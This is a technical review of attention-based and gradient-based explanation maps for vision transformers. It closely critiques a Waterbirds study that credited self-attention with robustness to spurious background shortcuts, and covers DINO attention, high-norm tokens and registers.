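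Vision transformers seem to preserve location fairly well. Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens in the final block still resembled their own patch more than any other part of the image, although tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that patch representations stay local deep into the network, but that the last layer spreads information across all of them. After that layer, a single patch token could correctly classify 75.75% of the validation images on average, and the best position reached 80.16%.

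The last layer's attention weights apply to the tokens as they are before this final mixing, so the map is more trustworthy than the worked example suggests. But a token that resembles its own patch overall can still carry a little information about the background, which may be enough to determine which of two kinds of bird the model predicts.

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), a paper on sending only the important patches of an image over a network, found that attention maps from the final layers shift towards the background, while rollout maps accumulate noise from the early layers. To address both problems, it applies rollout only to a selected range of layers.

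### Relevance maps

Chefer and colleagues built a map that depends on the class. It starts at the output, where the chosen class has a relevance of 1 and every other class has 0. Going backwards, each layer's relevance is divided among its inputs according to how much they contributed, with a correction that keeps the total at 1. This takes in the feed-forward layers and the skip connections. Each attention weight ends up with a relevance score, and the method multiplies this score by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It then drops negative products, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers together as rollout does:

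Ā_l = I + mean over heads of (∇A_l ⊙ R_l)⁺

Here ∇A_l holds the gradients, R_l holds the relevance scores, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. The map is again the class token's row of the product.

A few months later, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the approach to models that combine images with text. This version replaces the relevance scores with the attention weights, which makes it much simpler to compute.

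The gradient adds information about the value vectors, which the attention weights leave out. If token i attends slightly more to token j, the head's output for token i moves along v_j, so the gradient for that weight is g_i · v_j, where g_i is the gradient of the class score with respect to that output. A token whose value vector is zero therefore gets a score of zero in that layer, and a token whose value vector lowers the class score gets a negative score, which the method discards.

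The later version improves on rollout in the worked example but is not fully correct. If the value matrices still erase the bird's content, the class token starts at zero, and the class score is the amount of water content that token ends up with, the map gives the water 1.01 and the bird 0.36. The water now correctly ranks first, but the bird patch should get zero because it had no influence on this class score. It gets credit because its token collected water content in the first layer and passed it on in the second.

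Multiplying the layers together is supposed to correct for this kind of mixing, but Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, showed that the multiplication has almost no effect in the later version. For three layers, the product expands into the identity, plus the sum of the three weighted tables, plus products of two or three of them. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, the average entry in ViT-Base's weighted tables was about 0.00002, so the products were negligible. In effect, the method adds up what the class token took from each position across the layers and attributes the total to the patch at that position. This holds for typical models but does not follow from the formula, since Cui and Fan also constructed a toy model in which the products dominate.

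Some of the benefit of relevance maps comes simply from computing them for a specific class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven kinds of map on a transformer that classifies breast scans. When the gradient-based maps were averaged over all classes, they lost most of their advantage over plain attention in patch-removal tests.

*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) added explicit factors for how much each layer changes a token's length and direction, and extended the calculation to the feed-forward layers. The length and direction factors improved the overlap with the object's outline only from 58.3% to 60.3%, possibly because the gradients in the formula already contain much of the same information.

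### Disagreement between heads

Rollout and the relevance maps average over heads. If one head puts all its weight on the bird and another all its weight on the water, the average is the same as if both heads had split their weight evenly between the two. Averaging in a head with nearly uniform attention also dilutes the pattern of a more selective head.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, address this with a statistical filter. Their method has three steps:

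1. For each head number h, add the identity to that head's table in every layer and multiply the tables together, without averaging over heads. In ViT-Base this gives 12 combined tables.
2. In each combined table, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the entries. Set entries of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and all others to 0, where K is a setting that the user chooses.
3. Add up the filtered tables, weighting each one by the largest entry it had before filtering, and take the class token's row.

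A second version multiplies each attention weight by its gradient first, which makes the map depend on the class.

Ayyar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of Mexican buildings, 284 of which came with records of where people looked. The correlation with human gaze was 0.41 for rollout, 0.45 for the filtered map and 0.49 for the version with gradients. The gains over rollout are modest, given that scores typically varied by about 0.17 from image to image.

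The filtered tables are sparse even when the model's attention is not, so their sparsity does not by itself show that the model is focused. This is because in any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + K²) of them can lie K or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 20% for K = 2. The filter also keeps a token with a large weight even if its value is near zero.

The first step is questionable too. It links each head to the head with the same number in the next layer, but these heads have no special connection, because each layer combines the outputs of all its heads before the next layer starts. Abnar and Zuidema had noted that an analysis of single heads needs to account for this mixing.

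### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a map for convolutional networks, which have no attention weights to display. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps F_k, each recording how strongly one learned feature responds at every position. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to each feature map and averages it over all Z positions:

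α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y/∂F_k(p)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

map(p) = max(0, Σ_k α_k F_k(p))

The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 for the older networks in the paper, and has to be enlarged to fit the image. If rippled water raises the "waterbird" score and lowers the "landbird" score, the water can be bright in the "waterbird" map and blank in the "landbird" map.

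For a network such as ResNet-50, which averages its last feature maps and feeds the result to a linear classifier, α_k is proportional to the classifier's weight for feature k. The entries of the map, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, therefore add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor and a constant term. In this sense, Grad-CAM divides the score exactly among the positions of the last layer. However, the features at each position mix information from different parts of the image. Raghu and colleagues found that a ResNet's final features at one position were about equally similar to all parts of a broad area of the image, whereas a vision transformer's tokens were most similar to their own patch.

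To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers have to choose what replaces the feature maps. Only the class token enters the classifier, so the gradient is zero for every patch token after the last layer. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention in the last layer. Other adaptations use the patch tokens from an earlier point in the network, so "Grad-CAM" may refer to different computations in different transformer papers.

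### Why the two kinds of map are not comparable

An attention map shows shares of the information that tokens collect, while a Grad-CAM map shows estimated contributions to one class score. If a transformer's attention map highlights a bird and a convolutional network's Grad-CAM map highlights the water around it, comparing the two doesn't show that the transformer relies on the bird and the convolutional network on the background. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) draws the same distinction, explaining that attention rollout follows how information is routed through the network, whichever class it predicts.

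The worked example shows how misleading the comparison can be. With the altered value matrices, the transformer's class score depended only on the water. Last-layer attention and rollout were both brightest on the bird, while the gradient-weighted map of the same model was brightest on the water. A fair comparison has to measure the same thing in both networks, such as how much covering the bird or the background lowers the class score.

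How object-centred a given transformer appears depends on which map is used. Chefer and colleagues compared maps of ViT-Base with hand-drawn object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet pictures. They measured overlap as shared area divided by combined area, averaged over object and background. Wu, Duan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DeiT, another vision transformer.

| Map | Overlap, ViT-Base | Overlap, DeiT |
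|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 46.4% | 36.4% |
| Attention rollout | 55.4% | 39.4% |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Relevance map (2020) | 62.0% | 61.0% |

Rollout does better than Grad-CAM on one model and worse on the other. The relevance map does best on both, but high overlap with the object is a good sign only if the model relies on the object. Cui and Fan object to such tests in general because the tests rest on the assumption that a model uses the same features as a person would. This is a particular problem for research on shortcuts, because if a model recognises waterbirds by the water, an accurate map should overlap poorly with the bird.

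## The Waterbirds study that credited self-attention with robustness

Ghosal and colleagues compared vision transformers with convolutional networks on three datasets that contain a deliberate shortcut, and used attention maps to explain why the transformers did better. They published a preprint and a workshop paper in 2022 and a revised journal version in 2023 (in the journal's 2024 volume). The journal version covers more architectures, leaves out one of the preprint's two experiments on attention, and overturns one of the preprint's conclusions about architecture.

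### Results after large-scale pre-training

The main comparison is between three vision transformers and three BiT (Big Transfer) models, which are ResNets designed for large-scale pre-training. ViT-B/16 is ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, and S and Ti stand for "small" and "tiny". In the BiT names, R50 and R101 give the number of layers, and x3 means the network is three times as wide as a standard ResNet. All six models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 12.8 million images according to the journal version. They were then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with no correction for the shortcut.

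The study also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to predict whether a person has grey hair. The shortcut was gender, since 3,208 of the 4,010 training images of grey-haired people (80%) show men. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 89.3% | 94.1% |
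| ViT-S/16 | 22 | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 6 | 71.7% | 88.6% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 43 | 77.5% | 89.3% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 24 | 75.1% | 87.7% |

On Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 beat the largest BiT model by 8.8 points with less than half as many parameters. The standard deviations over the three runs were 2.0 and 1.0 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Every model except ViT-Ti fitted the whole training set, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the models differed in how well they generalised from those exceptions to new birds.

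Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers for longer than the BiT models and with a starting learning rate ten times as high. ViT-B/16 trained for 2,000 steps, the smaller transformers for 1,000 and the BiT models for 500. At 512 images per step, that is about 214, 107 and 53 passes through the 4,795 Waterbirds images. The number of passes could matter, because ViT-S/16's average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes, but its accuracy on minority images kept rising until about 50. The BiT models stopped training at roughly that point. Whether their accuracy had also levelled off is unknown, because the study doesn't show how it changed during fine-tuning.

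### Predictions on swapped and empty backgrounds

Worst-group accuracy doesn't show directly whether a prediction depends on the background. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues cut out birds along their outlines and pasted each one onto a water background and a land background. Their consistency measure is the share of correctly classified images whose prediction stays the same on the other background:

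consistency = (number of images classified correctly with the same prediction on both backgrounds) / (number of images classified correctly)

ViT-B/16 scored 93.9%, so changing the background reversed about 6% of its correct predictions. The transformers scored higher than the BiT models overall.

A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, because its answer would flip every time. But a classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 100%, so the measure means little without the accuracy. The measure also averages over all birds, about three quarters of which are landbirds, so it could hide a weakness on waterbirds. The test used 11,788 pairs, the same as the number of photographs in the original bird collection, so it probably included birds from the training set, which a model might recognise more easily.

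The third dataset, ColorMNIST, has handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. In training, all digits were white, with 90% of zeros on red or purple and 90% of ones on green or pink. When the experimenters changed the colours of the digit and the background at random, ViT-B/16 gave the same prediction for 100% of the image pairs. Consistency fell significantly when they put black digits on white backgrounds.

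In another experiment, they showed the Waterbirds models scenes of land and water without birds, removing the object but keeping the shortcut. They computed an "energy score" from each model's outputs. The score should separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The result is an AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen bird image as more familiar than a randomly chosen empty scene. Guessing would give 50%. ViT-B/16 reached 91.0% and the largest BiT model 59.0%.

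So the output of ViT-B/16 changed noticeably when the bird was missing, while the BiT model responded to empty scenes almost as it did to bird images. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, where the test images showed bald men (88.4% against 85.3%). On ColorMNIST, with digits from 5 to 9 on familiar colours, the figures were 98.8% and 84.1%. These results support the claim that the larger transformers respond more to the object, at least on Waterbirds, but they don't show which part of the network is responsible.

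### The attention maps

To explain the difference, Ghosal and colleagues computed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of all layers, for ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Without the class token, the result is a 576-by-576 table with one row for each patch. They took the 1, 5 or 10 highest values in every row and marked the corresponding patches in red on the photograph.

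The 576 rows all pointed to the same few patches, out of hundreds of possible ones. These patches lay on features such as the beak, claws and plumage, even in a picture of a waterbird on land. Ghosal and colleagues based their conclusion about the guiding role of self-attention on this pattern.

The rows are alike partly because of rollout itself. Multiplying by another layer's table replaces each row with a weighted average of rows, which makes them more alike. In the three-token example of the previous section, the bird token's and water token's weights on the bird differ by 0.5 after the first layer. If every layer had that same table, the difference would be 0.25 after two layers and about 0.0002 after twelve. ViT-B/16 has twelve layers, so its rows would probably have the same top patches whatever the model had learned. The informative part of the result is that these shared patches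 lay on the bird.

The evidence for that is a figure with a handful of photographs, from which Ghosal and colleagues single out one minority image. They did not measure how often the marked patches fell on the bird across the 5,794 test images, although they had already used the birds' outlines to build the consistency test. They also did not compare the maps with those of the same model before fine-tuning, so the pattern could come from pre-training.

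A similar figure shows ViT-Ti/16, whose worst-group accuracy was about 18 points lower. On majority images its top patches lay on the bird, but on the two minority images they lay on the background. Ghosal and colleagues infer a direct correlation between robustness and the patches that receive attention. Their comparison uses a few images per model, and the two models also differ fifteenfold in size. ViT-Ti/16 classified 71.7% of the images in its worst group correctly, so it would help to know whether it misclassified the two minority images.

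The majority images in that figure also show that a good-looking map can be misleading. Anyone who saw only those images would conclude that ViT-Ti/16 relies on the bird.

The journal version includes Grad-CAM pictures for a BiT model pre-trained on ImageNet alone. They show the same pattern, with the bird bright on majority images and the background bright on a minority image. Grad-CAM and rollout measure different things, so these pictures can't be used to rank the two architectures. But BiT, a convolutional network without self-attention, produced the same contrast as ViT-Ti/16, which suggests that the contrast accompanies weak robustness in both families.

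### The masking test

The preprint's second experiment on attention restricted fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models, only at test time, so that each patch could attend only to patches within a certain distance. The class token could still attend to every patch. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy and consistency fell steadily as the permitted distance shrank. At a distance of 2, the model failed completely on the smallest group. The preprint concluded that global attention is crucial for robustness to shortcuts.

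A drop in accuracy could occur because the model never trained with the mask, whether or not global attention protects against shortcuts. The softmax makes the remaining attention weights add up to 1, so if a patch normally gives 10% of its attention to its neighbours, the mask multiplies each of those weights by ten. Later layers then receive tokens unlike any in training.

The test took its design from *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021), which applied such masks to transformers classifying ImageNet photographs. The masks excluded any pair of patches further apart than the limit, horizontally or vertically. With a limit of 2, a patch in the middle of the image can attend to a square of 25 patches out of 576, or about 4%.

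As a control, Bhojanapalli and colleagues scrambled the mask so that it blocked the same number of pairs, but at random positions. In most cases this hurt accuracy much more than the local mask did, so the number of blocked connections alone could not explain the results. They also found that ordinary ImageNet accuracy declined only gradually under the local mask. The Waterbirds test has no random-mask control, so it is impossible to tell whether losing distant patches in particular makes the model rely on the background, or whether any comparable damage would.

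The fall in consistency rules out the possibility that the masked model classified every image as a landbird. A damaged model might do this, since 77% of the training images show landbirds, and its accuracy on waterbirds would then be zero, but its consistency would be 100%. The masked model's answers must instead have become more dependent on the background or more erratic. Accuracy for waterbirds on water would help to separate these possibilities, because a model that relied on the background would still classify them correctly.

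The mask also left the most relevant attention weights unrestricted, because the class token, which the model uses to predict the label, could still attend to every patch directly. The test therefore limited how patches exchange information before the class token collects it. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that this exchange matters mainly in early layers. Removing all attention between patches from the last blocks had relatively little effect on ImageNet accuracy, while removing it from the first blocks reduced accuracy severely. The masked Waterbirds model may have failed because its patches could no longer form a usable representation of the bird, not because attention could no longer select it.

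The journal version drops the masking test. Its results for Swin, a transformer that computes attention inside small windows, also make the preprint's conclusion harder to defend. The windows shift between layers and the network gradually merges patches, so only the last layers compare positions across the whole image. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, Swin-Base reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, close to that of ViT-B/16. A transformer with mostly local attention can evidently be about as robust on Waterbirds as one with global attention in every layer.

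### How the comparison changed between versions

In the preprint, the transformers lost their advantage when they had less pre-training data. DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size as ViT-B/16, reached a worst-group accuracy of 44.6% on Waterbirds after pre-training on the standard ImageNet photographs (ImageNet-1k). BiT models pre-trained on the same images reached 60–65%. The preprint concluded that transformers are much less robust than convolutional networks of comparable size when the pre-training set is small.

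The journal version replaces DeiT with DeiT-III, which has nearly the same architecture but a newer training recipe. It also adds Swin and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design features from transformers. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for models of roughly two sizes, although the largest BiT model is much bigger than the others in its size class.

| Model | Type | Pre-trained on ImageNet-1k | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k |
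|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | – | 89.3% |
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| BiT-R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | – | 85.5% |
| DeiT-III-Small | Transformer | 65.1% | 76.2% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 50.7% | 78.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 63.2% | 69.6% |
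| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 63.5% | 75.1% |

With ImageNet-1k pre-training, neither family is clearly ahead. DeiT-III-Base does best among the larger models, and Swin-Tiny does worst among the smaller ones. Results vary more widely once two other transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-1k are included. RVT, which was designed to be robust to corrupted and adversarial images, ranges from 48.2% to 67.8% depending on size, and PVT ranges from 34.5% to 57.5%. The journal version therefore concludes that both families have limited robustness after small-scale pre-training.

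The preprint's gap therefore came largely from its choice of transformer. DeiT-III-Base scores 25 points higher than DeiT-B, with the same pre-training images and almost the same architecture. That difference is larger than any in the table between a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size. The training recipe also matters after large-scale pre-training, where ViT-B/16 beats DeiT-III-Base by 6.8 points.

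*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also found an effect of training method. It compared how strongly vision transformers rely on features outside the object. A model trained with DINO, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's outputs, relied on these features less than two other models did.

With ImageNet-21k, the transformers do lead at both sizes, but by very different margins. DeiT-III-Base is 2.0 points ahead of the largest BiT model, while ViT-B/16 is 12.6 points ahead of ConvNeXt-B.

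Swin-Base and ConvNeXt-B give the cleanest comparison because they have almost the same number of parameters and need the same amount of computation per image. Swin-Base is 4.4 points behind after pre-training on ImageNet-1k and 10.8 points ahead after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. It uses self-attention in both cases, so self-attention alone isn't enough to produce an advantage. Self-attention may still help a model benefit from more pre-training data, but Swin and ConvNeXt also differ in other ways.

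Some CelebA results changed between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, the BiT models pre-trained on ImageNet-1k had worst-group accuracies of 88.3% (R50x3), 90.2% (R101x1) and 90.9% (R50x1), all above the 85.7–88.0% of the DeiT models. The journal version keeps R50x3 at 88.3% but lists R101x1 at 84.9% and R50x1 at 83.1%, with unchanged average accuracies and no explanation. DeiT-III scores 85.8–87.2% in that version, so the two families' ranges overlap. With ImageNet-21k pre-training, DeiT-III scores 88.7–93.7% and BiT 87.7–89.8%.

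### Augmentation during fine-tuning

Two tables in the journal version report tests of how much the fine-tuning recipe matters. Data augmentation alters training images to add variety. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. The models below are similar in size, and both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

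| Added to the default recipe | DeiT-III-Small | BiT-M-R50x1 | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.2% | 75.1% | 1.1 points |
| Mixup | 79.6% | 62.8% | 16.8 points |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 40.8% | 36.8 points |
| Mixup and CutMix | 76.6% | 52.1% | 24.5 points |
| RandAugment | 81.2% | 78.7% | 2.5 points |
| Random erasing | 72.5% | 75.9% | −3.4 points |

The transformer leads by a very wide margin when both models are trained with CutMix, but trails slightly when both are trained with random erasing. With the best recipe tried for each model, the transformer leads by 2.3 points (81.2% against 78.8%, which BiT reached with AutoAugment, a method similar to RandAugment). More augmentation did not always help, since DeiT-III-Small fell to 74.8% with Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and colour jitter (random colour changes) combined.

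Training recipes can change a convolutional network's score just as much. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on the Waterbirds dataset, after searching over learning rates, weight decay and training lengths with the aim of avoiding overfitting. Its accuracy on one minority group was 34.4%. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, which had fitted every training image, scored 60.0% in its worst group.

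### Frozen features and training from scratch

Pre-training might make transformers robust by giving them better features. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues used linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a new linear classifier on its output. All six models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

| Model | Worst-group training accuracy, linear probe | Worst-group test accuracy, linear probe | Worst-group test accuracy, fine-tuning |
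|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 89.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 39.3% | 35.9% | 85.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 13.2% | 0.1% | 71.7% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 100% | 68.3% | 80.5% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 98.2% | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 98.0% | 62.1% | 75.1% |

With frozen features, ViT-B/16 only ties the largest BiT model, and ViT-S/16 does far worse than any BiT model. Since the query and key matrices are also frozen, the attention these transformers learned in pre-training evidently gives them no advantage in this test. Their lead appears during fine-tuning, which adds 21.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 12.2 for the largest BiT model.

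Ghosal and colleagues conclude that strong pre-trained features alone don't explain the robustness. That seems right for a plain linear probe, but a low probe score doesn't mean that the features lack information about the bird. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed that such probes favour directions in which the features vary a lot. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, training tends towards the smallest weights that separate it with a fixed margin. The squared size of those weights equals

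Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of the features along direction k and v_k is how strongly the classifier uses that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1, using the bird costs 25 times as much as using the background to the same degree. A probe may therefore prefer the background even when the bird is easy to read from the features.

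Whitening removes this preference by giving all directions the same variance and making them uncorrelated. Holstege and colleagues found that it made probes more robust on standard shortcut datasets without using any information about the shortcut. The smaller transformers might therefore have scored low partly because their features vary strongly with the background.

The probes also differ in their number of input features. The largest BiT model gives its classifier 6,144 features, more than there are training images, while ViT-B/16 gives 768 and ViT-Ti/16 only 192. A classifier with 6,144 features can easily fit the exceptions individually, which probably explains BiT's near-perfect training scores.

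Fine-tuning updates the whole network, so the extra gain for transformers could come from the attention weights, value vectors, feed-forward layers or all of them together. Fine-tuning with the query and key matrices frozen would show how much the attention weights contribute, but neither version includes this test.

Without pre-training, the transformers' advantage in worst-group accuracy disappears. In the journal version, six models trained from scratch on Waterbirds all reached 100% training accuracy, but their worst-group test accuracy was close to 0%. Self-attention therefore did not make the transformers rely on the bird without other training data. Average test accuracy was 63–73% for the transformers and 54–59% for the BiT models.

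### Learning from the exceptions

Both versions also include an explanation that doesn't depend on attention maps: the pre-trained transformers generalise better from the few training images that contradict the shortcut. In the workshop abstract, Ghosal and colleagues call this the key to the transformers' success and do not mention self-attention.

The main evidence comes from removing training images that break the usual pairing of bird and background. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S/16 and BiT-M-R50x1 after deleting some of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, leaving five in the most extreme case. Worst-group accuracy declined for both models. It stayed higher for the transformer at every step, and fell to near chance for the BiT model once 90% of these images were gone.

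A second experiment shrank the whole training set while keeping the proportions of the four groups roughly the same. The models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Waterbirds on land | DeiT-III-Base | BiT-M-R50x3 | DeiT-III-Small | BiT-M-R50x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,795 | 56 | 82.5% | 80.5% | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| 1,199 | 13 | 71.7% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 63.1% |
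| 480 | 5 | 60.6% | 52.2% | 54.9% | 49.3% |

About 5% of the images contradict the shortcut in every row, yet all four models lose 21–28 points between the first row and the last. The number of these images therefore seems to matter as well as their share, although the number of other images also falls. The transformers lose somewhat less than the BiT models of corresponding size.

If self-attention had a built-in tendency to select the object, a transformer should need few exceptions or none. These results fit better with the account in which training moves attention towards whatever lowers the loss, since relying on the background raises the loss only on the exceptions. Pre-training on many varied images may help because the model already represents birds well, so a few dozen exceptions are enough to teach it to use those features. Attention could still be the part of the network that changes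 as it learns from the exceptions, but the attention maps of ViT-B/16 would then show the result of that learning, not its cause.

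## Whether attention falls on the object

Researchers began looking for objects in attention maps largely because of DINO. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for training image models without labels. DINO gives different random crops of the same photograph to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. In vision transformers trained this way, the class token's attention in the last layer traced the outlines of objects.

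### Object outlines in DINO

Caron and colleagues measured this by keeping the patches that together received 60% of the class token's attention and comparing them with the true object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs. The table gives the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) for each model's best head.

| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained with DINO |
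|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, 16-pixel patches | 22.0% | 27.3% | 45.9% |
| ViT-Small, 8-pixel patches | 21.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% |

All the models in a row have the same architecture, so self-attention alone does not produce the outlines. Training with labels improved the overlap by only 2 to 5 points over random parameters. The transformers in Ghosal and colleagues' main Waterbirds comparison were also trained with labels, so DINO's outlines are weak evidence about them.

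Researchers only partly understand why DINO behaves this way. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) analysed the method and found that its semantic features come mainly from matching two large crops of the same image. Adding small crops helped little when the amount of computation was kept the same. Nothing in the matching task refers to objects, and two large crops usually share some background too.

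Label-trained models do attend to objects, but earlier in the network. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViT-Base models trained in six ways and measured how much attention overlapped with objects in every layer, again using the best head. In all six, the overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6. It then dropped around the middle of the network in the label-trained model and in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. Their later attention maps showed sparse patterns that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent connection to the scene, yet their features kept improving in those layers. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the models have finished parsing the scene by then and are computing their output.

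A last-layer map can therefore miss the object even if the model used attention to find it in earlier layers. Attention rollout includes those layers, which may help explain why Ghosal and colleagues' rollout maps marked the bird.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that DINO's tidy maps were an exception. The maps of its successor, DINOv2, had isolated bright spots, often on empty background, and so did those of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. In DINOv2, the spots coincided with what Darcet and colleagues call high-norm tokens, whose vectors were about ten times as long as usual. These made up 2.37% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model and occurred at patches that looked much like their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of the training.

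Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models to read information from a single token. One test used the collection of bird photographs that the birds in Waterbirds come from.

| Token | Own position in the image | Bird species | Aircraft type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch token | 41.7% | 18.6% | 17.1% |
| High-norm patch token | 22.8% | 84.9% | 79.1% |
| Class token | – | 91.3% | 87.3% |

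A classifier could identify the species from a single high-norm token, typically from a patch of plain background, almost as well as from the class token. The high-norm token had lost much of the information about its own patch. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model detects patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

They proposed giving the model extra learned tokens for this purpose, called "registers", which correspond to no patch and which the model discards at the end. When they trained DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. Using DINOv2's features, an object-finding algorithm then located 55.4% of objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, up from 35.3%. The figure rose from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP.

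The location of a bright spot can be almost arbitrary. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens in an OpenCLIP ViT-Base to fewer than ten units in its feed-forward networks. Editing these units' activity let them make a high-norm token appear at any patch they chose, and the class token's attention followed it. They could also move it to a blank token outside the image, which left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Suppressing the units without a substitute reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs these tokens. But it may need them partly as somewhere to direct attention, because the researchers found that a constant term in the attention calculation could also replace them.

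Cleaner maps are not always more informative. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the last layer of DINOv2 models with registers so that the class token could draw only on patches. The output stayed almost the same in the small and base models but changed considerably in the large and giant models, because their class token was taking most of its information from the registers. For one image with a clean-looking map, the part of the giant model's output that came from patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were practically unrelated.

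Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on more architectures. They confirmed the main results for the giant DINOv2 model, including the cleaner maps with registers, but qualified several of the general claims:

- A bright spot on an attention map need not be a high-norm token. The large DINOv2 model had spots of very high attention at tokens of ordinary length.
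- Small models can have high-norm tokens too. OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many as a version several times its size. (Darcet and colleagues had already seen them in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, but in DINOv2 only in the three largest.)
- The storage pattern depends on the architecture. In a medium-sized DeiT-III, the longest 2% of tokens predicted the ImageNet class better than ordinary ones did (79.0% against 69.2%). In PVT, which shrinks its grid of patches in stages, they did worse (63.5% against 69.3%), but they revealed their own position perfectly.

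Baxevanakis and colleagues regard the cause of high-norm tokens as an open question.

### Patch Score and Point-in-Box

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are a symptom of a broader problem. They compare each patch's token x_p with the class token c, both taken from the end of the network, and call their cosine similarity the Patch Score:

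S_p = (x_p · c) / (‖x_p‖ ‖c‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A ResNet has no class token, so Shi and colleagues used the average of its final features instead. Their second measure, Point-in-Box, is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box annotators drew around the object. They computed it on ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object.

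| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

The transformers score 14 to 26 points below the ResNets. Registers remove the high-norm tokens but don't raise the score, and DINO scores low even though it has no high-norm tokens, so the high norm doesn't explain why background patches resemble the class token.

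Patches picked at random would, on average, score the share of the picture that the boxes cover. If the boxes covered about 43% of the picture, the label-trained transformer would be at chance level, so its score alone doesn't show that its attention favors the background.

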